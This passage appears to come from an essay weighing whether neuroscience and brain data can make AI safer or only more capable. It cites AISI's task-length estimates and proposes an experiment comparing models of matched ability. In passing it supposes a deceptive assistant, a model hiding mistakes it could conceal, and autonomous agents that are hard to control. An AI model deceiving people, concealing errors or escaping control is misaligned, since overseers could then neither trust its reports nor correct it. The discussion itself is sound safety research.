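The task-length trend is also less settled than the neuron trend, which covers decades. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models did better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can barely measure further progress.

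A project's results need to arrive while they are still useful. If the current trend continued, the tasks that AI can complete would become about 50 times longer during a two-year study. A study of a specific weakness in today's models could easily be obsolete by the time it finished, as happened with the original ARC puzzles. Studies of what people value, or of how they behave when uncertain, should stay useful longer because people change slowly. Better AI may also speed up the research, as it has with correcting connectomes, but it won't make monkeys learn tasks faster or speed up scanning sessions. The pace of AI progress therefore seems to be a decisive objection to waiting for a human connectome, but not to running a month-long online experiment.

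### Safer, or just more capable?

Brain-derived methods might also speed up AI development more than they make it safer. The measured benefits of brain-tuning so far have been in speech and language skills. Donoso presents brain data mainly as a way to improve performance on a wide range of tasks, including reasoning and planning. Better planning would help a deceptive assistant as much as a well-behaved one.

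Even the roadmap contains a proposal with this problem. Anthony Zador, who wrote the section on an "evolutionary curriculum", suggests training AI agents in stages that follow the order of evolution, from basic movement to complex thought. He hopes this would prevent bizarre mistakes that no animal makes and produce agents that people could "domesticate". But he also expects the agents to learn from less data and pursue several goals on their own in unfamiliar places, which would probably make them harder to control if the domestication failed.

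Safety and capability often overlap in perception. A car that recognises a child in a snowstorm, for example, is both more capable and safer. But this overlap doesn't justify methods that improve planning in the hope that the system will also behave well.

Brain data is too expensive to be an attractive way to make AI models more capable. A company that wants a model with better language skills can buy more computing power or train it on another model's activity, which worked about as well as training on fMRI data in the speech experiments. If brain recordings ever became cheaper per bit than behavioural data, every AI company would have a reason to use them. Brain recordings are most useful to safety researchers when they provide information that behaviour can't, especially about honesty or caution rather than general skill.

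Researchers can test the objection by comparing models of equal ability. They would fine-tune one model on brain data, then measure its general skills and its conduct, such as how often it admits a mistake it could hide. They would train a second model without brain data until it had the same skills. If the first model still behaved better, the brain data would have made it safer and not just more capable. If the two behaved alike, any improvement in conduct would have come from capability, and the developer could have achieved it for less money without brain data.
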